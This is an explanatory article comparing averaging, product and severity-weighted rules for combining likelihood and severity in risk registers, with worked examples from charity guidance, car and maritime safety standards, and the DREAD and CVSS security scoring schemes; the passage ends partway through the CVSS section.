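# How risk scores combine likelihood and severity: the average, the product and severity-weighted rules compared

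## The three rules and why the choice changes the ranking

A risk register is a list of the things that could go wrong for an organisation, a project or a country. Each entry usually describes the harm and gives estimates of how likely and how bad it would be, the person responsible for it and the measures already in place. A small charity's register may be a spreadsheet with a dozen lines. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) contains 95 risks to the whole country, from flooding to the failure of the power grid, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

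Likelihood is the probability or frequency of a harm, for a stated event and period. The UK government estimates the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five years, but of malicious acts over two, because malicious threats change faster. Severity, which many registers call "impact" or "consequence", is how bad the harm is if it happens. An analyst may state it in a natural unit, such as deaths or euros, or as a rank, such as the UK register's scale from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic).

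People combine likelihood and severity into one score so that they can put all the risks in a single order. When one risk is both likelier and worse than another, it clearly comes first. When one is likelier and the other is worse, the two numbers alone don't settle the order. Such cases are common because many real lists mix frequent small harms with rare large ones, according to Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post on the work of the risk analyst Tony Cox.

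The Charity Commission's *Charities and risk management (CC26)* (2010), guidance for charity trustees in England and Wales, recommends rating risks by likelihood and severity to prioritise and filter them. One specimen entry, for disappointing fundraising, has a likelihood of 4 out of 5, a severity of 4 out of 5 and a score of 20. The product of the two ratings is 16 and their average is 4, so the Commission must be using another rule.

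### The three formulas

No authority has settled how to combine likelihood and severity. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not specify how to combine them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that this definition allows several methods. A regulator could multiply probability by severity and add up the results over all possible harms, or could assess severity first and estimate probability only for systems whose potential harm passes some threshold. Starting with probability instead would put a different set of systems in the high-risk class.

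Engineers do not all use the same rule either. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), a paper on industrial safety systems, presents multiplication as one common way to combine likelihood and severity when both are numerical. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, describes how the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, adds ranks instead. These ranks stand for roughly logarithmic steps, so adding them is closer to multiplying the underlying quantities than to averaging them. Krisper considers the choice between adding and multiplying arbitrary when the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they give only an order. Eight to Late similarly criticises multiplication, which project managers typically adopt "without any justification".

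Brayé, Bricout and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming*, set three candidates side by side. Their subject is AI software for hospitals, and their main concern is an optimisation model that uses such scores. They write *l* for likelihood and *s* for severity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Likelihood stays below 1, because a harm that is certain to occur is no longer a risk. Severity stays above 0, because a risk involves harm by definition. The formulas are:

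- the averaging rule: score = (*l* + *s*) / 2
- the product rule: score = *l* × *s*
- the severity-weighted rule: score = *l* × *s*²

Other severity-weighted rules raise severity to a different power above 1. The square is the usual choice and is often called the "quadratic form".

According to Brayé and colleagues, the average weights likelihood and severity equally, which gives a balanced assessment. The product highlights risks where both are high. The quadratic form gives more weight to severity, for cases where the main concern is how serious the harm would be, even if it is only moderately likely. They leave the choice to the panel of experts who assess each system.

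The average and the product are both symmetric, so symmetry does not distinguish them. Swapping likelihood and severity changes neither score. The "balanced assessment" in the remark about the average also does not mean that balanced risks rank highest, and the example below shows close to the opposite. The paper's experiments measure how fast different solvers handle each formula, so showing the effect on a ranking takes a separate example.

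### Four risks under the three rules

Take four invented risks, with likelihood and severity both between 0 and 1. (There is no risk C, because C stands for a constant further down.)

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Averaging rule | Product rule | Quadratic form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: frequent nuisance | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 (2nd) | 0.09 (3rd) | 0.009 (4th) |
| B: common, moderate harm | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 (3rd) | **0.18 (1st)** | 0.054 (2nd) |
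| D: occasional, serious harm | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 (4th) | 0.12 (2nd) | **0.072 (1st)** |
| E: rare, worst possible harm | 0.05 | 1.0 | **0.525 (1st)** | 0.05 (4th) | 0.05 (3rd) |

Each rule ranks a different risk first, so a team that could deal with only one would choose a different risk under each rule, even though the risks themselves are the same in every column. E ranks first under the average and last under the product, and D moves from last under the average to first under the quadratic form.

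Scores are comparable only within a column. B scores 0.45 under one rule and 0.18 under another, but that doesn't mean the second rule treats it as a smaller risk. Acting on every risk that scores above 0.1 would cover all four risks under the average, two under the product and none under the quadratic form.

E has the greatest severity on the list, yet it ranks first under the average, which gives severity no special weight, and only third under the severity-weighted rule. The paper's description of the quadratic form includes the words "even if the likelihood remains moderate". A likelihood of 0.2 is perhaps moderate, but E's 0.05 is so low that squaring severity does not make up for it, because the square of 1.0 is still 1.0. On this scale, squaring shrinks the scores of the milder harms, so A loses nine tenths of its product score while E loses nothing.

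The example is designed to make the rules disagree, with each risk on the list more severe but less likely than the one above it. If one risk were at least as likely and at least as severe as all the others, all three rules would put it first. The choice of rule matters only when comparing two risks where one is more likely and the other more severe.

### Why the order reverses

A small piece of algebra links the average to the product:

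*l* × *s* = ((*l* + *s*) / 2)² − ((*l* − *s*) / 2)²

The product equals the square of the average minus the square of half the gap between likelihood and severity. For B, the average is 0.45 and half the gap is 0.15, so the product is 0.2025 − 0.0225 = 0.18. For E, the average is 0.525 and half the gap is 0.475, so the product is 0.2756 − 0.2256 = 0.05. E has the larger average but the smaller product because its likelihood and severity are much further apart.

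If the sum of likelihood and severity is fixed, the product is therefore largest when the two are equal. The average does not depend on the gap between them, so it ranks lopsided risks higher than the product does. This moves E from last place to first.

For a fixed sum of likelihood and severity, the quadratic form *l* × *s*² is largest when severity is twice likelihood. D, where severity is three times likelihood, is the closest of the four to that ratio, and its score of 0.072 is about 95% of the maximum for its sum. A and E are far from that ratio, in opposite directions.

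The same effect appears with the whole-number ratings that most registers use. Krisper shows two grids with likelihood from 1 to 4 and severity from 1 to 3, adding the ratings in one and multiplying them in the other. The pairs (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) all add up to 4, but their products are 3, 4 and 3, so multiplying ranks (2, 2) above the other two. Here multiplying only breaks a tie, but with five steps on each scale it can reverse an order. A risk rated (5, 1) ranks above one rated (2, 3) when the ratings are added, 6 to 5, and below it when they are multiplied, 5 to 6.

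Medical physicists count this as a weakness of multiplication. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on particle-beam cancer treatment, says that multiplying ratings for severity, occurrence and detection can give too much weight to intermediate ratings. A larger score therefore need not mean a higher risk in any sense that matters for a decision, particularly when severity is high and occurrence is low. This fairly describes what happens to E, but whether it is a mistake depends on what the numbers are. If 0.05 is a real probability and 1.0 is a real amount of loss, the product is the loss to expect on average, and E does have the smallest expected loss of the four.

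### Equal-risk lines

The difference between the rules is easier to see on a graph with likelihood on the horizontal axis and severity on the vertical axis, where each risk is a point. All the points that a rule gives the same score, C, form an equal-risk line, and each rule has its own family of these lines.

The averaging rule's lines of equal score are straight and slope down at 45 degrees. The product rule's are hyperbolas, which are steep where likelihood is low and nearly flat where it is high. Eight to Late calls these curves "iso-risk contours" and uses them to explain Cox's results about risk matrices. The quadratic form's lines are also falling curves, but at any given point they are half as steep as the hyperbola through that point.

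The steepness is the trade-off a rule implies, or how much severity must fall per unit rise in likelihood to keep the score unchanged. For small changes, it equals the rate at which the score rises with likelihood divided by the rate at which it rises with severity. Under the product rule these rates are *s* and *l*, so the trade-off is *s*/*l*. Under the quadratic form they are *s*² and 2*ls*, which gives *s*/(2*l*). Under the average both are one half, so the trade-off is always 1.

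| Rule | Equal-risk line for score C | Trade-off | At A | At D | At E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | *s* = 2C − *l* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | *s* = C / *l* | *s*/*l* | 0.11 | 3 | 20 |
| Quadratic form | *s* = √(C / *l*) | *s*/2*l* | 0.06 | 1.5 | 10 |

Suppose new evidence raises the likelihood of E from 0.05 to 0.06. Under the average, cutting severity from 1.0 to 0.99 keeps the score the same. Under the product rule, severity has to drop to about 0.83, because the likelihood has risen by a fifth, and under the quadratic form it has to drop to about 0.91. The average adds the same amount to the score for each percentage point of likelihood, whether the risk goes from 5% to 6% or from 80% to 81%, while the other two rules respond to the proportional change.

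If D's severity is halved from 0.6 to 0.3, then to keep the same score its likelihood has to rise from 0.2 to 0.5 under the average, to 0.4 under the product and to 0.8 under the quadratic form. Anyone choosing a rule can ask, without any algebra, how much more often the milder harm would have to happen to be just as bad.

### A regulator that changed its rule

The Charity Commission's earlier guidance gave likelihood and severity equal importance, and charities usually multiplied the two ratings. A remote catastrophe, rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, then scored 5, the same as an insignificant event that happened all the time, rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity. By 2010 the Charity Commission was reporting that many people regarded the rare catastrophe as more important. Averaging the ratings would also have produced a tie, at 3 each. Any rule that treats likelihood and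 severity alike gives two risks the same score when one has the other's ratings swapped.

The Commission's new formula multiplies the two ratings, then adds the severity rating again. The rare but catastrophic risk now scores 10 and the frequent but trivial one scores 6, so they fall in different colour bands on the Commission's chart. The fundraising entry scores 4 × 4 + 4 = 20. According to the guidance, some people would add severity twice.

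The formula adds severity once more to the product of severity and likelihood, which is the same as multiplying severity by likelihood plus one. The five likelihood ratings therefore act as 2 to 6 instead of 1 to 5, so at equal severity the most likely risks score three times as high as the least likely ones, instead of five times. This gives severity more relative weight, but severity still enters only to the first power, so the formula is not a severity-weighted rule of the kind that Brayé and colleagues list. The Commission has not revisited the matter since. The Risk Collaborative's *Rethinking Risk* (2026) dates the substance of the guidance to June 2010 and calls for a refresh.

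### The order of work

Krisper divides risk scoring into identifying the factors, rating them, combining the ratings, ranking the results and deciding what to do. Rating has to come before the choice of a formula, because a formula can only be right or wrong for numbers with a known meaning. Gasiola and colleagues point out that an AI system may have a tiny chance of causing harm in one interaction but a large chance of doing so in at least one interaction during a year, and the two figures would put the system at different places on any of the lines above.

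Once the scales are fixed, an analyst can choose between averaging likelihood and severity, multiplying them, and giving severity more weight. The next step is to draw a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity categories with a priority in each cell. The matrix comes after the choice of rule because the lines of equal risk determine where the boundaries between priorities should run. The analyst can then test the ranking on real data in which harms have been counted, before deciding where to spend money on reducing them.

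## Fixing what the likelihood and severity numbers mean

An analyst has to state the event and period that each likelihood covers, and know how much information each likelihood or severity number carries. A rating of 4 out of 5, for example, carries less information than a count of four deaths.

### Probability of what, over what period

Suppose a product injures someone once in every million uses, and people use it ten million times a year. The likelihood of an injury is 0.000001 per use. The chance of at least one injury in a year is 99.995%, and the expected number of injuries is ten. An analyst could accurately enter any of these three figures in the likelihood column.

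The definition of likelihood can change the ranking. A warehouse might have ten petty thefts a year, at 1,000 euros each, and one break-in every two years, at 5,000 euros. In an average year, thefts cost 10,000 euros and break-ins cost 2,500. If the analyst instead defines likelihood as the chance of at least one event in a year, and events occur at random, thefts get a likelihood of almost 1 and break-ins get 0.39. Multiplying by the cost of one event gives about 1,000 for thefts and 1,970 for break-ins, so break-ins rank first. With the chance of at least one event in a day, thefts score about 27 and break-ins about 7, so thefts rank first again.

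The yearly version goes wrong because a probability can't exceed 1, so ten thefts a year count for barely more than five. An expected number of events has no upper limit. Switching from years to months divides every expected number by twelve, which leaves the order unchanged under both the product rule and the quadratic form. For rare harms, the choice between probability and expected number hardly matters, because an event that happens 0.1 times a year on average has a 9.5% chance of happening at least once in a year.

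Likelihoods in one list also need to cover the same period, but the UK register estimates some over two years and others over five. A threat with a steady 10% chance each year has a 19% chance of occurring within two years and a 41% chance within five, so anyone comparing the two kinds of estimate has to convert one to the other's period.

The severity figure also has to describe the same event as the likelihood. If a building site has ten falls a year and one fall in 10,000 is fatal, the expected number of deaths is 0.001 a year. An analyst who multiplies the likelihood of any fall by the severity of the worst fall gets ten deaths a year. This mistake is easy to make in a register with neighbouring columns for "likelihood" and "worst-case impact".

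### Four kinds of scale

The idea that numbers on different scales allow different arithmetic owes much to *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946). A British committee had spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensation, and Stevens thought its members disagreed about what measurement is. He sorted scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

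| Scale | Permitted change | Stevens's example | Example in a risk register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any relabelling | numbers on football players | fire, fraud, flood |
| Ordinal | any renumbering that keeps the order | hardness of minerals | minor, moderate, severe |
| Interval | a new unit and a new zero point | Celsius temperature | severity on a logarithmic scale |
| Ratio | a new unit only | length | deaths, euros, events per year |

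On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters, not the size of the gaps between them. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) gives the example of an air-quality scale that runs from 1 for unhealthy to 5 for excellent, where the numbers 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23 would work just as well. On an interval scale the gaps matter too, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as many deaths" makes sense.

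Probability cannot be rescaled as quantities on a ratio scale can, because certainty is always 1. The expected number of events is measured on an ordinary ratio scale, since an analyst can count events per day or per year.

### Krisper's case against arithmetic on ranks

Most risk registers rate likelihood and severity on ordinal scales and then multiply or add the ratings. Krisper argues that these calculations have no mathematical basis. Multiplying "high" by "moderate" is meaningless, and replacing the words with 3 and 2 doesn't help, because the numbers only stand for the labels and their product, 6, doesn't measure any defined quantity.

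The problem shows up when two teams number the same five levels differently. Krisper lists several numberings, including 1 to 5, 0 to 4 and a series that doubles at each level. Suppose a frequent minor harm has the highest level of likelihood and the lowest of severity, and an unlikely medium harm has the second level of likelihood and the third of severity.

| Numbers for the five levels | Frequent minor harm | Unlikely medium harm | Ranked first by the product |
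|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | unlikely medium harm |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 | unlikely medium harm |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 × 1 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 | frequent minor harm |

The judgment of each harm stays the same from row to row, and only the numbering of the levels changes. Numbering from 0 also gives the frequent minor harm a score of 0, however often it happens. The ranking depends on the numbering under averaging too. With the levels numbered 1 to 5, the frequent minor harm averages 3 and the other harm 2.5. With the levels numbered 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the averages are 5 and 6.5.

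If ratings show only order, very few formulas can combine them. According to *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (2009), a formula for inputs on a common ordinal scale can use arithmetic only in operations that depend solely on order. Marichal gives medians as an example. With just two ratings, the only options are to take the larger or the smaller, and even that assumes that a likelihood of 3 is equivalent to a severity of 3.

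Those formulas also fail if analysts may renumber the two scales separately, because the numbers then give only the order of the levels on each scale. When one risk is likelier and the other is more severe, a consistent formula must therefore either always favour the likelier risk or always favour the more severe one. A panel can still judge each combination of levels directly, as the designers of some risk matrices do, but then the arithmetic adds nothing to the panel's ranking.

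Stevens was more lenient than Krisper. He wrote that, strictly, nobody should take the mean of ordinal data, but that doing so in many cases "leads to fruitful results" and a ban would probably serve no good purpose. He added that such a mean is wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. This seems the more useful view because it draws attention to the size of the steps. Krisper's objection is decisive if nobody knows how much worse "severe" is than "moderate", but many registers define their levels, for instance as bands of cost, and those ratings give more information than order alone.

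### A ranking should survive a change of unit

When quantities have real units, a scoring rule can be tested by changing the units and checking whether the ranking stays the same. Marichal sets out the general principle that a statement about measurements is "meaningful" if it stays true, or stays false, whenever a scale is replaced with another acceptable version of it. If a register ranks flood above fire with losses in euros, but fire above flood with the same losses in thousands of euros, the ranking depends on the choice of unit. This can happen when the score is the average of likelihood and loss.

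This test and three modest requirements almost completely determine the form of the score. Here *l* is the likelihood, expressed as a probability or an expected number of events, and *s* is the severity in a natural unit.

1. The score rises in a straight line with likelihood. A coin toss between a 10% and a 20% chance of some harm is simply a 15% chance of it, so its score should lie midway between the other two.
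2. A harm that cannot happen scores zero.
3. At equal likelihood, a worse harm scores higher.

The first two requirements mean that the score is the likelihood multiplied by some weight that depends only on severity:

score = *l* × *g*(*s*)

Now take two risks that tie, so that *l*₁ × *g*(*s*₁) = *l*₂ × *g*(*s*₂). The ratio of their weights must then equal the inverse ratio of their likelihoods. A change of unit multiplies both severities by the same factor *k* and leaves the likelihoods alone. If the ranking doesn't depend on the unit, the risks must still tie, so the ratio of their weights can't have changed:

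*g*(*ks*₂) / *g*(*ks*₁) = *g*(*s*₂) / *g*(*s*₁)

For any two severities, some likelihoods will produce a tie, so the ratio of their weights depends only on the ratio of the severities. If two deaths weigh four times as much as one, then 2,000 deaths must weigh four times as much as 1,000.

Let doubling the severity multiply the weight by 2ᵃ, where *a* is whatever number makes this true. Quadrupling the severity is two doublings, so it multiplies the weight by 4ᵃ, and an eightfold increase multiplies it by 8ᵃ. The same reasoning covers fractions of a doubling, and because the weight always rises with severity, there is no room for it to jump about in between. Apart from a constant that affects every score equally, the result is:

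score = *l* × *s*ᵃ, with *a* greater than 0

The product rule is the case *a* = 1 and the quadratic form is the case *a* = 2, so both pass. The choice of exponent depends on how much worse we judge a large harm to be than a small one, and we cannot settle that by reasoning about units. The averaging rule fails the unit test, and it also fails the second requirement because it gives an impossible harm a score of half its severity.

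The second requirement rules out formulas that pass the unit test but give a positive score to some harms that can't occur. One such formula adds the likelihood to the logarithm of the severity. It passes the unit test because a new unit adds the same constant to every score. The Charity Commission's formula, which amounts to severity × (likelihood + 1), also passes. The Commission's ratings start at 1 for "remote", so a zero never arises in practice, but with real probabilities the formula would lead trustees to work on disasters that can't happen.

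An analyst can get around the test by writing a reference amount into the formula, for example (*l* + *s* / 10 million euros) / 2. Anyone who converts the losses to dollars then has to convert the 10 million too, so the ranking stays the same. The average is now meaningful in Marichal's sense, but the ranking depends on the reference amount. With 10 million euros, one percentage point of likelihood counts as much as 100,000 euros of severity, whether the loss is small or large. The analyst has to justify that figure. Risk registers that divide every loss by the largest one on the list also use a reference amount, but nobody has had to justify it. A rule that counts deaths beyond the tenth double has a built-in amount as well, which may be sensible. The derivation covers only formulas that contain no such amounts.

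### The theorems behind the derivation

Mathematicians have proved more general versions of this result, which go back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. He argued in 1959 that the scale types of the variables severely limit the formulas that can connect them. According to Marichal, János Aczél and colleagues later worked out the case where the inputs and output are all ratio scales and each input has its own unit. The formula must be a product of functions, one for each input, and each function must satisfy *g*(*xy*) = *g*(*x*) × *g*(*y*). The weight in the derivation above has this property. If the functions are continuous, they must be powers.

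Luce had used the argument to explain why people's judgements of loudness and brightness follow power functions, but he came to doubt this use. He was uneasy about deriving a fact of psychology from the scientist's freedom to choose a unit. William Rozeboom criticised the argument in 1962, and Luce largely conceded. In 1990 he replaced it with an assumption about the stimuli that an experiment could refute. The objection is much weaker against risk scores, because people design them and can require that the design not depend on the currency.

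A related theorem does not require the score to rise linearly with likelihood. *Determining merged relative scores* (1990) considers continuous scores whose ranking must stay the same when the unit of each input is changed separately. Such a score must be a steadily rising or falling function of a product of powers, here *l*ᵇ × *s*ᵃ. If both exponents are positive and a higher score means a higher priority, this ranks risks in the same order as *l* × *s*ᵃᐟᵇ. So if likelihood is an expected number of events over a period chosen by convention, the analyst ends up with the same family of rules.

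*On the possible merging functions* (Aczél and Roberts, 1989) examines how to merge several people's numerical judgements into one. According to Luce's account of the results, statements such as "A scores higher than B" are meaningful only under the geometric mean if each judge uses a ratio scale with a separate unit, swapping the judges makes no difference, and the merged number matches the judges' number whenever they all agree. The geometric mean multiplies the *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. For likelihood and severity, that is the square root of *l* × *s*, which ranks risks in the same order as the product rule.

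This does not prove that the product is better than the quadratic form. The quadratic form fails only the condition that swapping the inputs makes no difference. That condition is reasonable for a panel of equals, but likelihood and severity are different things and don't have to be interchangeable.

The arithmetic mean is the only symmetric rule that returns the shared value when all inputs are equal and gives meaningful rankings when the inputs are measured on interval scales with the same unit but separate zero points. Logarithmic ratings of likelihood and severity are on such scales if one step on each represents the same multiplicative factor.

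### When adding ranks is right

On a logarithmic scale, each step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. If that factor is ten, the rank is an exponent, so rank 3 represents ten times as much as rank 2 and a hundred times as much as rank 1. Adding exponents multiplies the quantities, as in 10² × 10³ = 10⁵. An analyst who adds a logarithmic likelihood rank to a logarithmic severity rank is therefore applying the product rule. Counting the severity rank twice gives the quadratic form, because 2 × log *s* is the logarithm of *s*².

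The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, calculates a risk index in its guidelines for Formal Safety Assessment by adding a frequency index and a severity index. A frequency index of 3 stands for 0.001 events per ship per year, 5 stands for 0.1 and 7 stands for 10. Severity indices of 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 deaths, or their equivalent in injuries.

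| Accident | Frequency index | Severity index | Sum | Expected deaths per ship per year | Product of the indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very frequent, slight injuries | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0.1 | 7 |
| Occasional, serious injuries | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Rare, about ten deaths | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.01 | 12 |

The sums follow the expected deaths exactly. Multiplying the indices would rank the very frequent accident last, although its expected harm is ten times that of either of the others. If severity were counted twice, the occasional accident would score 9 and the rare one 11. This two-step gap corresponds to the hundredfold difference between their scores under the quadratic form.

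The analyst also needs to know what the ranks mean to settle the earlier comparison between a risk rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity and a risk rated 2 and 3. If each rank stands for a tenfold step, adding the ratings is right and the first risk is ten times as large as the second. If the ranks are proportional to real amounts, multiplying is right and the second risk is slightly larger.

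The car industry's ISO 26262 adds three ranks for severity of injury (1 to 3), exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where a fault would be dangerous (1 to 4), and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 is hardest for the driver to control). Exposure and controllability together represent the likelihood of injury once a fault has occurred. According to Krisper, the sum sets the level of care required. A sum of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest, while anything up to 6 needs only ordinary quality management. If a fault is as hard to control as possible, the mildest injury at the highest exposure and the most severe injury at the second-lowest exposure both add up to 8 and get level B.

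The steps of the exposure scale are only loosely logarithmic. Rank 2 covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, rank 3 those that an average driver meets once a month or more, and rank 4 those that arise on almost every drive. It isn't clear which rank fits a situation that comes up six times a year. An engineer may also measure exposure by duration instead of frequency, and Krisper warns that switching between them can change the rank entirely. A manoeuvre that takes a few seconds on every trip is very common by frequency but rare by duration. The choice of rank matters because, by Krisper's account, moving a borderline case from level D to level C could halve the development effort.

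Adding ranks reproduces the product rule only if each step multiplies likelihood and severity by the same factor. Suppose each likelihood step doubles the frequency while each severity step multiplies the harm by ten. Adding the ranks then treats a doubling of frequency as equal to a tenfold rise in harm, which amounts to ranking by *l* × *s* to the power 0.3. Severity counts for much less than under the product rule, although nobody chose that weighting. With tenfold likelihood steps and severity steps of about 3.2, adding the ranks instead gives the quadratic form. Krisper similarly criticizes mixing a linear scale with a logarithmic one, because one step in each has the same effect on the score but a very different effect on the real risk.

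Even matched scales lose information at their ends. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. The car gets 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the plane gets 4 and 1. Multiplying gives the car the higher score, 6 to 4, and adding gives both a 5. Krisper puts the car's leakage at about 100 litres a year, but half a litre a week is 26 litres a year, so the plane's 200 litres are nearly eight times as much. Adding fails to rank the plane higher because the top impact class holds everything above 10 litres and because the frequency rating treats two leaks a year as one.

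### What an average of ranks hides

The size of the steps matters just as much when a single risk has several possible outcomes. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked experts on the risks of AI to spread 100% of probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The group's online chart, *Severity × Likelihood*, numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and calls their probability-weighted average the "expected severity". In its worked example, which is not a survey result, the chances are 20% for negligible, 30% for minor, 30% for substantial, 15% for severe and 5% for catastrophic harm, so the average is 2.55.

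Catastrophe contributes 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to the average level of 2.55, about a tenth. This treats a catastrophe as only five times as bad as a negligible harm, which the experts can hardly have meant. MIT FutureTech doesn't state how much worse each level is than the one below. If each is ten times as bad, the levels weigh 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the expected harm is 683 times a negligible one. Catastrophe accounts for 500 of the 683, or 73%, and severe harm for another 22%. On this tenfold scale, 683 corresponds to a level of about 3.8, close to "severe", whereas 2.55 lies between "minor" and "substantial".

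Changing the severity numbers can also reverse the order of two risks. Suppose an invented risk has a 20% chance of minor harm, a 70% chance of substantial harm, a 10% chance of severe harm and no chance of catastrophe. Its expected severity on the chart is 2.9, compared with 2.55 for the example, and its chance of substantial harm or worse, shown on the other axis, is 80%, compared with 50%. It therefore sits above and to the right of the example, where risks are meant to be more urgent. But if each severity level counts ten times as much as the one below, its expected harm is 172, about a quarter of the example's 683.

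The two risks tie if each level is twice as bad as the one before. The invented risk is worse if the steps are smaller, and the example risk is worse if they are larger. Few people would call a harm catastrophic if it were only twice as bad as a severe one.

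## Averaging likelihood and severity

Under the averaging rule, a point of likelihood always counts as much as a point of severity, whether the harm is almost certain or almost impossible. Very different cases can therefore get the same score.

| Case | Likelihood | Severity | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible catastrophe | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Certain non-event | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
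| Even chance of middling harm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Only the last of these can hurt anyone. Banning exact zeros from the register doesn't help much, because a one-in-a-million chance of the worst harm still scores slightly more than 0.5, while a 60% chance of a harm with severity 0.39 scores 0.495.

### Two losses that change places

Risk X is a 50% chance of losing €100,000, and risk Y is a 10% chance of losing €400,000. To average likelihood and severity, an analyst first has to divide each loss by a reference amount.

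| Rule | X | Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, losses divided by €1 million | 0.30 | 0.25 | X |
| Average, losses divided by €500,000 | 0.35 | 0.45 | Y |
| Product, in euros | 50,000 | 40,000 | X |
| Quadratic form, in billions | 5 | 16 | Y |

The product rule ranks X first and the quadratic form ranks Y first, whatever the reference amount. Under the average, changing only the reference amount can change which ranks first.

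If the analyst divides losses by €1 million, one percentage point of likelihood counts as much as €10,000 of loss. X is 40 points likelier than Y, and those points count as much as €400,000 of loss. Y's loss is only €300,000 larger, so X ranks higher. If the analyst divides by €500,000, the 40 points count as much as only €200,000, so Y ranks higher. The ranking reverses at a reference amount of €750,000, where the two risks tie.

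If a register divides each loss by the largest one on the list, the order of X and Y can depend on an unrelated risk. When the largest loss is €500,000, Y ranks above X. Adding a possible fire that would cost €1 million moves X above Y, although nothing about X or Y has changed.

The ranking also depends on the period over which events are counted. Suppose X and Y are recurring losses, with 0.5 and 0.1 events expected per year. With losses divided by €1 million, X scores 0.30 and Y scores 0.25. Per month, the expected numbers are about 0.042 and 0.008, so X scores 0.07 and Y scores 0.20. The average therefore fails the previous section's test, that a ranking should not change when the unit does.

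### What the average rewards

A team can also use a score to measure how much it has achieved by reducing a risk. Suppose one project cuts the likelihood of a nuisance from 0.9 to 0.8, and another cuts the likelihood of a catastrophe with severity 1 from 0.02 to 0.01. The average falls by 0.05 for the nuisance and by 0.005 for the catastrophe, so the first project gets ten times as much credit.

The severity of the nuisance doesn't affect that credit, but it does affect the credit under the product rule. If the nuisance has a severity of 0.1, both projects receive a credit of 0.01. If its severity is 0.01, halving the chance of catastrophe receives ten times as much credit as reducing the nuisance.

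Reducing the catastrophe's likelihood to zero would lower its average only from 0.51 to 0.50, so it would still rank above a 60% chance of a harm with severity 0.3. The average also gives too much credit for reducing the severity of very unlikely events. Cutting the severity of a one-in-a-million event from 1 to 0.8 lowers the average by 0.1, twice as much as the nuisance project does.

### DREAD

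These problems matter in practice because software security has relied on sums and averages for years. Microsoft's DREAD scheme stands for damage, reliability of the attack, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In *Writing Secure Code*, David LeBlanc and Michael Howard told readers to rate each factor from 1 to 10, add the ratings and divide by five.

In a 2007 post on a Microsoft blog, LeBlanc tested the formula on two extreme cases. One was a well-known nuisance such as pop-up windows, rated 1 for damage and 10 for everything else. The other was a flaw that is hard to find but "causes the heat death of the universe", rated 1 for discoverability and 10 for everything else. Both score 8.2, which he called "an obvious malfunction".

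Multiplying the five ratings would not have helped, since both products are 10,000. The tie comes from giving every factor the same weight.

LeBlanc's replacement uses only three levels, low, medium and high. It starts from damage (1 to 3), adds up to 2 points for reliability and affected users, and then up to 4 for exploitability and discoverability. He thought this gave damage the heavy weight it deserves. But his own two test cases still tie at 7, with the nuisance scoring 1 + 2 + 4 and the end of the universe 3 + 2 + 2. He warned readers not to apply his system, or any other, without thinking.

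The spacing of the rating levels can also distort the score. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a chapter from a security course, lists a version with ratings from 0 to 10. Compromising non-sensitive administrative data gets 9 for damage, and destroying the entire information system gets 10. A flaw already in the public domain gets 8 for discoverability, and one visible in a web address bar gets 10. Adding the ratings therefore gives the difference between those two discoverability levels twice the weight of the difference between compromising administrative data and destroying the whole system. According to the chapter, Microsoft no longer uses DREAD, but various companies and government organisations still do.

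### CVSS: from a sum to a panel's ranking

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its owner is FIRST, a US non-profit organisation that supports computer security teams. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, sets out the formula of version 3.1. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, it is:

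base score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10

Impact covers the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Exploitability measures how easy an attack is. It is the closest thing to likelihood in the base score, though it is not a probability. Impact can contribute up to 5.9 points and exploitability up to 3.9, so the formula is a sum that gives severity more weight.

One flaw allows a complete takeover, but only by someone with physical access and high privileges who can carry out a difficult attack with a user's help. Another leaks a little data to anyone on the internet.

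| Flaw | Impact | Exploitability | Sum, rounded up | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete takeover, very hard to exploit | 5.87 | 0.12 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Small leak, very easy to exploit | 1.41 | 3.89 | 5.3 | 5.5 |

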